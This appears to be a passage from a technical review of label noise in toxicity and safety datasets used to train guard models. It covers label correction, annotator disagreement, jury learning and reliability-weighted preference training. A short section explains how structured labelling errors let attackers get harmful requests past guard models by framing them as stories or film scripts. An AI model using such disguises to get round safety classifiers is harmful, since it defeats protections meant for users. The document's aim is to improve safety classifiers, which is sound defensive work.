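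A second, smaller check gave a much better result. Zhu and colleagues drew 200 items from each of three datasets, and one annotator decided the true labels after reading explanations from two versions of ChatGPT. The share of correct labels rose from 91.0% to 95.3% on Civil Comments, from 89.3% to 95.9% on BeaverTails and from 91.5% to 96.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF. But the method changes so few labels that it would have affected only about ten of the 200 items from Civil Comments, so the larger check is better evidence for that dataset. The other two datasets had only the smaller check.

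The two checks also produced different error rates for the original labels, 9% in one and about 20% in the other. The annotators may have applied different standards of toxicity. The original labels also follow an unusual standard, because Zhu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% of its original annotators had called it toxic. Under this rule, a comment that seven out of ten annotators found acceptable is labeled toxic, and an auditor who goes by the majority would call that label an error.

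The method looks more useful for choosing which labels people should re-examine. Zhu and colleagues estimate that it saves about 90% of the work of finding toxic comments marked as non-toxic, assuming such comments make up 3% of the dataset. Their own check suggests it would save only a little over half the work, because annotators found errors just 2.2 times as often among flagged comments as among unflagged ones.

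### Classifiers trained on the corrected labels

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately on the original and the corrected labels. In one test, the test labels came from the same version of the dataset as the training labels. In the other, they used only test items on which the two versions agreed. The table shows F1 for Civil Comments and accuracy for the other datasets, both in per cent, with results for the original training labels first and the corrected ones second.

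| Dataset | Test labels from the same version | Test items with undisputed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxicity | 69.83 → 73.49 | 72.52 → 74.28 |
| Civil Comments, severe toxicity | 7.86 → 46.48 | 8.25 → 26.53 |
| BeaverTails | 88.44 → 92.14 | 91.64 → 92.05 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.04 → 91.38 | 90.22 → 91.28 |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 49.72 → 68.81 | 48.01 → 63.16 |
| Anthropic red-team | 79.26 → 82.13 | 82.12 → 82.88 |

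Most of the gain on BeaverTails came from changing the test set. When both classifiers were tested on the same undisputed items, the gain fell from 3.7 points to 0.4. The correction changes labels to match those of similar texts, so the corrected test labels are easier to predict whether or not they are more accurate.

The undisputed items are a fairer test, but they still favour a classifier trained on smoothed labels. They exclude every text whose label conflicts with its neighbours, and such a classifier would do worst on those texts. This could explain part of the 15-point gain on the harmlessness data, where the original labels contained almost no information to recover.

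Tests on the 2,000 comments that people had checked avoid some of this problem. F1 rose from 47.3% to 53.9% with BERT and from 41.3% to 55.2% with GPT-2. F1 could rise even if the correction added more errors than it removed. About 90% of the flagged comments in the sample had gone from non-toxic to toxic, so a classifier trained on such labels will probably mark more comments as toxic. This raises F1 if the original classifier was missing too many toxic comments, as the one for severe toxicity clearly was. Lowering the original classifier's threshold might produce some of the same gain, but Zhu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

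### When similar texts share an error

The neighbour method, like SiDyP and SelectiveRM, compares similar texts, so it misses errors that those texts share. It can also reverse correct labels. Suppose annotators marked 60% of one kind of harmful text as safe because the danger takes some expertise to recognise. A typical text of this kind then has six neighbours marked safe and four marked harmful. The wrong label scores 0.83 and the correct one 0.55, so the method is more likely to change the 40% of labels that were right than the 60% that were wrong.

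Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating a separate matrix for each group of similar texts. This would help if the error rate varied between groups but stayed below one half. Above one half, the method would treat the wrong labels as correct.

Similar embeddings do not guarantee the same true label either. A careful answer and a reckless answer to a question about a dangerous subject can use many of the same words. One example correction from Zhu and colleagues involves an answer to the question of how vaccines cause autism. According to the answer, researchers believe that mercury and formaldehyde in vaccines are responsible, but it adds at the end that no proven evidence supports a causal link. The method changed the label from unsafe to safe, though many careful judges would have kept the original.

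### Disguised requests in WildGuardMix

*Paved with True Intents* provides more recent evidence of shared errors. For the paper, six university students relabelled 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset for training guard models. They did not see the original labels, which the paper attributes to automated labellers. About 70% of the prompts were adversarial, meaning they used a story, role-play or research pretext that could hide a harmful request.

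The students agreed with the original labels on 72.5% of prompts. Another 15.2% were labeled safe in the dataset but judged harmful by the students, and 12.3% were labeled harmful but judged safe. The first kind of disagreement was more common for adversarial prompts (18.7%) than for the others (7.0%).

*Paved with True Intents* describes the last two figures as shares of the prompts originally marked safe. They appear to be shares of all adversarial and all non-adversarial prompts, because weighting them by group size gives exactly the overall 15.2%. If so, the error rate among adversarial prompts marked safe is higher than 18.7%, and it would be 37% if half of the adversarial prompts were marked safe.

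These figures are not error rates for WildGuardMix as a whole, because the researchers selected prompts on which an ensemble of classifiers was uncertain. Many of the disagreements may also be close calls. On 225 prompts, the students agreed with one another at a Cohen's κ of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If about half of their labels were "harmful", they agreed on about 78% of prompts, only slightly more often than they agreed with the original labels. Some changes reflect a strict standard. For example, one student rated a request for an insult about someone's hairy back "completely harmful".

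The new labels seemed somewhat better for training. Replacing the original labels with the students' labels, while keeping the same prompts and training method, raised average F1 on held-out data from 0.800 to 0.811. A gain this small could be due to chance.

Even so, the difference between adversarial and other prompts suggests that the noise is structured, meaning that the chance of an error depends on how a request is worded. A guard model trained on these labels can learn to treat a request as safe because it is framed as fiction. The neighbour method could reinforce this mistake because embeddings capture style as well as content. A dangerous request inside a story may have harmless stories as its neighbours, and the method would then flag its correct label as an error.

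Attackers can also exploit errors on disguised requests more easily than random errors, a difference that an average error rate does not show. If a guard model misses a random 2% of harmful prompts, an attacker has to try about 50 different prompts to get one through. If it instead misses 2% because it accepts every request written as a film script, an attacker who discovers this can get almost anything through.

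Correct labels alone may not solve the problem. After training on the students' labels, a guard model based on Llama-3.1-8B still made 205 errors on WildGuardTest, 69% of which were harmful prompts misclassified as safe. In many of these cases, the model treated the cover story as the user's real intent.

### "Needs Caution" and the choice of standard

Some labels are right under one safety policy and wrong under another. In *AEGIS2.0*, annotators could mark a text as "Needs Caution" if they lacked the context to judge it or were unsure. An example in the instructions is "Off-course you want to hurt me!" If a guard model answers only safe or unsafe, its developer has to choose which label these texts get. Ghosh and colleagues counted them as safe for all their reported results, which gives a permissive model. They also describe a defensive version that counts them as unsafe, but leave its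 results to future work.

The choice between the permissive and defensive policies can reverse a label. Suppose three annotators vote safe, Needs Caution and unsafe, and the developer converts the votes before counting them. The permissive policy counts Needs Caution as safe, so the text is labeled safe by two votes to one. Under the defensive policy, that vote counts as unsafe and the label becomes unsafe by the same margin.

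Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a gaming assistant can tolerate more dark humour than a product for businesses. If a business trains its classifier on labels made to the more permissive standard, some of them will be wrong by its own standard. These errors all mark harmful texts as safe, and they fall on the texts closest to the line between the two. If 10% of the texts are ambiguous and the business wants to block them all, a classifier that fits the labels perfectly will let all of them through. With enough data, flipping 10% of the labels at random would not have this effect.

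No method that relies on agreement between labels will find these errors, because the labels consistently follow a policy. Correcting the loss for random flips would not help either. The business needs the original votes, or new labels from people who know its policy.

Keeping the middle category during training would postpone the choice. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, do something similar for reward models trained on graded preferences, where annotators mark one response as, for instance, "slightly" or "significantly" better. Earlier methods assign each grade a fixed margin or a fixed soft label, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the thresholds between grades along with the scores, and report that this matches or beats the fixed schemes on chat, reasoning and safety tasks.

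The same statistical model, ordinal regression, works for single texts. If s is the harm score and t₁ and t₂ are the learned thresholds, then

P(safe) = σ(t₁ − s)

P(safe or Needs Caution) = σ(t₂ − s).

With thresholds of −1 and 1, a text with a score of 0 has a 27% chance of being labelled safe, 46% Needs Caution and 27% unsafe. After training, a permissive developer could block only texts that score above 1, while a defensive developer could use the same guard model to block all texts that score above −1. An annotator who hesitates between neighbouring grades would also do less damage than one whose doubt is recorded as a definite "safe", but any bias that annotators share would remain.

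### Wrong labels in the test set

Developers usually test guard models on labels from the same kind of source as the training labels. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, a classifier with a true accuracy of A has a measured accuracy of

A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e.

With 10% of the test labels wrong, a classifier whose true accuracy is 95% scores 86%, and one whose true accuracy is 90% scores 82%. The gap between them narrows from five points to four, but the more accurate classifier still scores higher. Results on BeaverTails give a sense of the size of this effect. The same BERT classifier, trained on the original labels, scored 88.4% on the original test set and 91.6% on the undisputed items.

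Label errors that follow a pattern can make a worse classifier score higher than a better one. Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts, and 100 of them are disguised harmful requests that the labellers marked as safe. A guard model that classifies those 100 as safe and all the others correctly scores 100%, while a perfect guard model scores 90%. A developer who picks the model with the higher score will deploy the one that attackers can fool.

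Published comparisons cannot rule out a milder version of this. On WildGuardTest prompts, the guard model WildGuard, trained on WildGuardMix, had an F1 of 0.889, and Ghosh and colleagues' model scored 0.821. On Ghosh and colleagues' own test set, WildGuard scored 0.819 and their model scored 0.868. Each model beat the other on the benchmark that came with its training data. But the prompts in each benchmark also resemble the matching training data, so familiarity with their style could explain the advantage without any shared errors.

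Testing on a second dataset is a weaker safeguard if its labels are related to those of the first. Ghosh and colleagues labelled their responses with three language models, chosen partly for how well their labels correlated with WildGuard's. If a certain disguise leads WildGuard to classify harmful content as safe, those models may make the same mistake, and the error can then appear in both datasets.

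People who have not seen the existing labels could relabel part of a test set to look for such mistakes. They would need a random sample of the items on which two datasets or models agree, as well as items on which they disagree, because a shared error causes no disagreement. In Zhu and colleagues' larger check, annotators judged nearly one in five of the labels that the method had left alone to be wrong. The sample would also need extra undisputed items from the categories that attackers are most likely to use.

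## Training toxicity classifiers on annotator disagreement

Relabelling disputed texts helps only if the new judges can settle them, and some toxicity researchers doubt that anyone can. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, argue that many subjective tasks have no single right answer, and that reducing annotators' labels to one answer discards the information in their disagreements. On this view, if 3 of 10 annotators call a message a threat, a classifier should learn from their votes.

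They also argue that majority voting itself creates noise. Two similar sentences can get opposite majority labels even when annotators apply their own standards consistently. Suppose 40% of a large pool of annotators would call each of two near-identical messages hateful, and three randomly chosen annotators vote on each message. Each message then has a 35% chance of being labelled hateful, and the two labels differ 46% of the time.

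*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, states that majority voting typically favours a Western, White, male perspective and suppresses minorities' views on toxicity and safety.

### Choosing a jury

For Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, recording the share of votes is not enough, because a developer also needs to know who disagrees and why. Their system predicts how individual annotators would rate a new comment and lets the developer choose whose ratings count:

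1. Convert the comment into an embedding with BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets.
2. Combine it with embeddings for an annotator and the groups that annotator belongs to, and predict the annotator's toxicity rating from 0 to 4.
3. Fill 12 seats with annotators who match the developer's specification, such as six women and six men, and average their predicted ratings.
4. Repeat this with 100 juries and take the median result.

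The training data contain 107,620 comments, each rated by five of 17,280 annotators. If a rating of 1 ("slightly toxic") or higher counts as toxic, annotators disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 usable juries gave non-White people 2.9 times the representation they had in the original data. On average, a jury reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided the annotators more than usual.

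### How far disagreement follows background

Jury learning also provides some of the best evidence that disagreement is more than carelessness. A standard classifier's predictions of individual ratings on new comments were off by an average of 0.90 points. Adding annotators' groups, such as race, gender and political affiliation, lowered the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities lowered it to 0.61. Knowing who the annotator is would not help predict random slips, so much of the disagreement must be consistent. But adding groups accounts for less than a third of the improvement, which suggests that individual habits matter more than the recorded demographics.

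The standard classifier was also less accurate for some groups of annotators than for others. Its error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, compared with 0.62 and 0.65 for the full model.

However, insincere ratings can also be consistent. A worker who clicks "not toxic" on everything is the easiest to predict. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) tried to remove such workers from a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. They excluded 19 of 123 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 each rated all 350 conversations, so differences between groups of raters cannot be due to the groups seeing different texts.

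Raters in some racial groups agreed with each other more than raters in other groups did. Latine raters had the highest agreement on one measure and White raters on two others. But these measures don't show how often two groups reach different verdicts. More direct evidence comes from an earlier study that Aroyo and colleagues cite, in which the toxicity ratings of African American and LGBTQ raters differed significantly from those of other raters.

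The DICES ratings still contain errors. A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered yes to any of 16 questions, so a rater who wrongly answered yes 1% of the time would mark about 15% of safe conversations as unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design needs more work.

### Learning how much each annotation should count

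*Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) combines several annotations of a text into a soft label. This label is a weighted share of the votes on that text, unlike the averaged labels in mixup or labels based on preference strength. If two of six annotators call a response toxic, equal weights give a soft label of 0.33. If the method gives those two annotators weights of 0.35 each, the label becomes 0.70.

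A second network reads the text and sets the weights, so an annotator can count for more on some kinds of text than on others. Training repeats four steps:

1. Compute soft labels for a batch of texts with the current weights.
2. Take a trial training step with the classifier on those labels.
3. Test the trial classifier on examples with clean labels, and adjust the weight network to lower the loss for the worst group (the outer loop).
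4. Undo the trial step, recompute the soft labels, and train the classifier on them (the inner loop).

Here a "group" is a combination of topic and true label, such as toxic responses about gambling, not a group of people. The aim is to stop the classifier from relying on misleading phrases. In the response data, 82% of non-toxic responses contain "I cannot" and 81% contain "I'm sorry", so a classifier could learn to treat cautious wording as a sign of safety. It might then classify a response as non-toxic even if it explains how to reach the dark web, because it adds a warning. If such responses have a high loss in the clean data, the outer loop can give more weight to the annotators who labeled them toxic.

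Cheng and colleagues used three datasets. Two came from a security company, one with 6,941 questions in 15 classes and the other with 28,194 responses in two classes. Three people and three language models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2) labelled each text. About 1,000 examples per dataset had clean labels for the outer loop. The third dataset, HateXplain, contains social media posts labelled by three people, and Cheng and colleagues added labels from the same language models.

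The table gives average accuracy across groups, followed by accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

| Training labels | Questions | Responses | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous labels only | 30.6 / 12.9 | 79.7 / 61.3 | 70.0 / 63.6 |
| Majority vote | 73.8 / 66.6 | 79.2 / 59.6 | 71.4 / 65.0 |
| Separate model for each annotator, then a vote | 70.7 / 56.6 | 81.1 / 57.9 | 77.2 / 69.8 |
| Share of votes | 74.8 / 67.7 | 85.5 / 62.6 | 74.3 / 68.8 |
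| Clean examples only | 65.3 / 54.1 | 85.0 / 67.1 | – |
| Learned weights | 78.4 / 69.4 | 89.8 / 77.8 | 79.2 / 72.5 |

Training on vote shares worked better than training on majority labels on all three datasets, even though the evaluation used a single correct label for each text. This may be partly because six annotators can split three to three, which makes the choice of majority label arbitrary. Discarding every disputed text greatly hurt performance on the question dataset, where unanimous labels are much harder to get because there are 15 classes.

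Learned weights did best throughout, but they also used clean labels, which majority voting and vote shares did not. On the responses, training on the clean examples alone gave an average accuracy of 85.0%, well above majority voting on the full training set. Adding the crowd's labels with learned weights raised that average by 4.8 points and worst-group accuracy by 10.7 points. Training with learned weights takes about twice as long as training with vote shares.

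Cheng and colleagues assume that each text has one true label and that at least one annotator gave it, although they present the method as a way to capture diverse perspectives. On HateXplain, the "true" label is the majority vote of three human annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports a Cohen's κ of only 0.46 for their agreement, so many of those votes were probably split. A classifier can therefore score well on HateXplain by predicting the majority label, without representing people who disagree with it.

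### Inferring one preference from conflicting votes

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, also look for a single underlying answer when annotators disagree, but without clean labels. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), adapts a statistical technique from Dawid and Skene (1979) to preference pairs that several people have judged.

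Each annotator j has a table of probabilities Cⱼ(t, y), which gives the chance that they answer y when the true preference is t. The possible answers are response A, response B and a tie. If πₜ is the share of all pairs with true preference t, then for one pair

P(true preference is t) ∝ πₜ × ∏ⱼ Cⱼ(t, yⱼ).

The method proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate the true preference for every pair from the annotators' answers and tables.
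2. Update each annotator's table by comparing their answers with those estimates, and update the shares πₜ.
3. Repeat until the estimates settle, then drop the pairs whose most probable answer is a tie.
4. Train on the most probable answer for each remaining pair, with a smaller weight on the loss when reliable annotators disagree.

RE-PO judges annotators by whether they agree with the language model in training, whereas RGPO judges them by whether they agree with one another.

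Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on 10,461 pairs from MultiPref and 11,824 from HelpSteer2. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with a simple vote among annotators and with RGPO.

| Dataset and loss | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 50.8 → 52.0 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 73.1 → 80.1 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 54.6 → 55.8 |
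| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 44.3 → 46.4 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 31.0 → 38.5 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 |

RGPO improved all 12 results, and eight of the improvements were statistically significant. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first annotations as one person's, all the second as another's, and so on. The gains on that dataset are therefore weak evidence that the method can recognise reliable annotators.

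Much of RGPO's benefit may come from leaving out disputed pairs. A simple vote classified 12% of MultiPref pairs as ties, while RGPO classified 29%. With DPO and Llama, using the inferred preferences alone raised the win rate from 35.6% to 37.5%, while using the loss weights alone raised it only to 35.8%. Removing the pairs annotators felt least confident about gave 36.1%, so Huang and colleagues conclude that filtering cannot explain the whole gain. However, they did not test removing the same number of pairs based on how evenly the votes split.

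The reliability scores also partly measure how annotators use the "tie" option. A score is the average probability of a correct answer over the three possible true preferences, so an annotator who never answers "tie" can score at most 0.67. The average score on MultiPref was 0.65. Many of the lowest scores belonged to annotators who had labelled very few pairs.

The loss weights give a divided vote less influence, but they do not turn it into a soft label. With Huang and colleagues' preferred formula and equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and a seven-to-three split has 0.56. The loss on both pairs still keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas a soft label of 0.7 is best fitted by a margin of 0.85. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly gives a genuine tie a reliability of one half, which removes the pair's influence on training.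 A soft label of 0.5 would instead teach the model that the two responses are about equally good.

### Three votes out of ten

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO only on helpfulness, but the same calculation works for safety labels. Suppose 3 of 10 annotators call a message a threat, each annotator is right 80% of the time, and threats are as common as harmless messages. The odds against a threat are then (0.8/0.2)⁴, or 256 to 1, so the inferred label is 0. Training on vote shares would instead set the target at 0.3, and Cheng and colleagues' learned weights could produce any target between 0 and 1.

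When three of ten annotators flag a message, the training target should be 0 if those three misread a joke or clicked the wrong button. If all ten understood the message but disagree about what counts as a threat, 0.3 is a better target, though it only roughly estimates the share of the wider annotator pool who would flag it. With ten votes, that share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. With 104 raters, as in DICES, and the same 30% share of flags, the range would be about 21% to 39%.

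Both targets are wrong if only the three understand the message, for example because it is a coded threat against their own community. Suppose that of 100 messages, 80 are harmless, 10 are open threats that everyone recognises, and 10 are coded threats that only the same three people recognise. The Dawid–Skene technique starts from the majority's answers and labels all the coded threats harmless. It also estimates that the three have a false alarm rate of 11% and that the seven who missed the threats make no errors. Adding more messages in the same proportions would not change this result.

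In DICES, in-house safety experts labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority of the crowd considered them safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have known more or simply applied a stricter policy. Either way, a method that measures reliability by agreement would probably have scored them as unreliable if they had been three of ten raters.

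The learned weights can favour a knowledgeable minority if the people who provide the clean labels recognise the same threats as that minority does, and a jury can favour it if the developer knows whom to include. In Gordon and colleagues' study, 7 of the 16 moderators said they had given groups more or less voice according to the groups' relevant experience or knowledge. The system can also change the jury with the topic, such as by reserving half the seats for women when a comment contains the hashtag #MeToo.

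### From a score to a decision

A deployed classifier has to block a message or let it through. At a threshold of 0.5, targets of 0.3 and 0 both let the message through, so keeping the disagreement protects users only if the developer also reconsiders the threshold. If missing a threat is four times as bad as blocking a harmless message, the threshold should be 0.2, and a message that scores 0.3 is blocked. A classifier trained on the inferred label of 0 would score the message like any harmless one, so a lower threshold would catch it only by blocking harmless messages too.

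This calculation treats 0.3 as the probability that the message is a threat. If 0.3 is instead the share of people who see a threat, setting the threshold means choosing what share is enough for the message to count as one. Zhu and colleagues made this kind of choice when they used a 30% cut-off for Civil Comments.

The share also depends on who votes. Suppose 60% of a targeted community and 20% of everyone else consider a message a threat. The share is 0.3 in a pool where the community makes up a quarter of the voters, and 0.4 on a jury where it holds half the seats. At a threshold of 0.35, only the jury blocks the message. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 for the original pool would block it too, but would also block messages that 30% of people in every group consider threats.

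Jury learning needs a threshold as well. Gordon and colleagues classify a comment as toxic if the median jury's average rating is at least 1. Their system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, so a developer can see when a decision depends on one or two seats.
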